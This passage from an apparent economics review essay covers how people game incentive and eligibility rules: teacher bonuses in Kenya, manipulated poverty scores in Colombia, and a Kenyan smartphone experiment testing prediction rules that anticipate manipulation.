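With individual bonuses, pupils continued to gain on both kinds of test. None of the five-year gains with group bonuses was statistically significant at the 5% level. After the first year, pupils in the group-bonus schools generally did better only on repeated and multiple-choice questions, which are the easiest to coach. A shared bonus gives each teacher less reason to make an effort, so teachers in these schools may still have done the easy coaching but made less effort to teach better.

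The figures can also be used to estimate how much learning lasts while the bonuses continue. Individual bonuses raised combined maths and language scores by about 0.15 standard deviations after one year and 0.44 after five. If every year had added as much as the first and pupils had forgotten nothing, the five-year gain would have been about 0.77. The lower figure could be explained by pupils keeping about 70% of their earlier gains each year. This estimate is rough because the bonuses may not have been equally effective each year, and about half of the original pupils had left or missed the final tests.

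Half of the bonus schools lost their bonuses after three years, so the lottery also made it possible to test whether gains last after bonuses end. Muralidharan does not report those schools' later results, so the follow-up shows that gains can build up while bonuses continue, but not that they last without them.

### Poverty scores in Colombia

Public programmes often use a score to decide who can receive help. From 1994, Colombian municipalities interviewed households about their homes, education and work, and a formula turned the answers into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. Urban families with a score of 47 or below could get subsidised health insurance. Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, analysed about 18 million individual records from urban areas.

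Local officials learned the formula sometime after July 1997. After that, many more families had scores at or just below 47 than just above it. Household surveys that had no effect on benefits showed no such jump, so a change in actual poverty is unlikely to explain it. These surveys served the same purpose as the unrewarded exam in Kenya.

Camacho and Conover also looked for groups of families in the same municipality whose answers in a given month were almost identical. Of the families with these suspicious answers, 97% scored below the cutoff and 91% were interviewed after 1997. The recorded scores usually matched the answers, which suggests most of the manipulation involved false answers rather than altered scores. According to *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), the manipulation in Colombia corresponded to 7% of the national health and social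 security budget.

The jump at the cutoff is what the threshold models predict, because a family gains nothing from a score lower than it needs. In these models, however, the person being judged decides whether to game. Camacho and Conover focus instead on local politicians in Colombia, who could win votes by helping families qualify. The jump was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive. It also appeared to be smaller where more people read newspapers or where there were more community organisations, which may have made manipulation riskier. The difficulty and risk of gaming can therefore depend on someone other than the applicant.

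Applicants also game such scores themselves. Björkegren and colleagues cite a study in Indonesia in which a census added a question about flat-screen televisions. People who had been asked this question reported 16% lower ownership in a later survey, apparently to seem poorer.

In programmes like these, qualifying through a real change would mean becoming poorer, which nobody wants, so the gaming-only model fits well. The Colombian records show that gaming can be widespread when officials know the formula, but they don't show how people choose when they can also improve.

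### A rule built to withstand gaming

*Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2023) describes a field experiment in Kenya that tested whether a decision maker can prepare for gaming by measuring in advance how hard it is. An app recorded how 1,557 people used their smartphones, in imitation of lenders who use phone records to decide how much credit to offer.

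1. Record how people normally use their phones, and collect information such as their income.
2. Offer randomly chosen rewards for changing particular habits, such as making more calls, to find out how easily people can change each one.
3. Use these results to predict how people would respond to any given rule, and choose the rule that should be most accurate after they respond.
4. Pay people if the rule classifies them as, for example, high earners, and compare its accuracy with that of an ordinary rule.

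People found it easier to change how many outgoing calls and texts they had than how many incoming ones. They changed texts more easily than calls, which cost more. Complex measures, such as how much the length of calls varied, were harder to manipulate than simple averages.

The method assumes that each further change in a habit takes more effort than the last. Suppose a rule gives a habit a weight of *w*, and changing the habit by *m* units takes effort *cm*²/2. A person does best by changing it by *w*/*c*, which adds *w*²/*c* to their score. If *c* is the same for everyone, all scores rise equally and the decision maker can subtract the increase, but if *c* varies between people, the score partly measures how good they are at gaming.

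For example, with a weight of 1, someone with a *c* of 1 gains 1 point and someone with a *c* of 2 gains half a point, a difference of 0.5. Halving the weight cuts this difference to 0.125, a quarter of its previous size, but only halves the contribution of people's original habits. Reducing a weight can therefore improve a decision maker's predictions even though it loses some information.

Björkegren and colleagues found that some people could manipulate their phone use much more easily than others, and that it was easier for those who described themselves as good with technology. This conflicts with the common assumption that manipulation is equally hard for everyone. Shrivastava and colleagues need that assumption for their result that a higher threshold can fully offset gaming.

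The rule that anticipated gaming was more accurate than the ordinary one. The experiment also varied how much people knew about the rules, and disclosing the details reduced the ordinary rule's performance by 17% on average and the other rule's by 6%. The 2020 version of the paper gave 23% and 8%, so the sizes depend on the analysis, but the rule that anticipated gaming did better in both versions. Work on the paper continues under the title *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026).

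The participants could not really improve, because using a phone like a high earner does not raise a person's income. Björkegren and colleagues state that their model leaves out behaviour that affects the outcome. Their method treats every rise in a feature as something to correct for. A lender who used the method on a feature such as savings might give too little weight to changes that make people better borrowers.

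### People do not always know the rule

People in the Kenyan and Colombian programmes took time to learn how they worked, whereas most of the models assume that agents know the rule and immediately choose their best response. Some of the Kenyan teachers did not fully realise until the first award ceremony that absent pupils reduced their chances of winning a prize, and the programme had a larger effect in the second year. In Colombia, many people at first believed that having an interview was enough to qualify for benefits, and many local politicians arranged more interviews around elections. They focused on the score only after they learned that it mattered.

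People may also respond to what they believe an algorithm rewards. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh cite a study by Goergen and colleagues (2025), which found that candidates for jobs, school places and research studies tend to present themselves as more analytical when an algorithm assesses them. This shows that people adapt to an assessor whose exact rule they may not know, but not that their analytical ability has changed.

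Ebrahimi and colleagues (2025) study how people misread a classifier when deciding where to put their effort. Such mistakes can change whether someone improves or games the classifier. When the test and the homework count equally, the student in Kleinberg and Raghavan's example chooses to study. But a student who wrongly believes the test counts for 80% of the grade expects 2.4 points from an hour of cheating on it and only 2 from an hour of studying, so they cheat.

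Disclosing the rule would lead this student to study, but in the phone experiment disclosure made the rules less accurate. A decision maker therefore has more reason to explain a rule that rewards improvement than one that people can only game.
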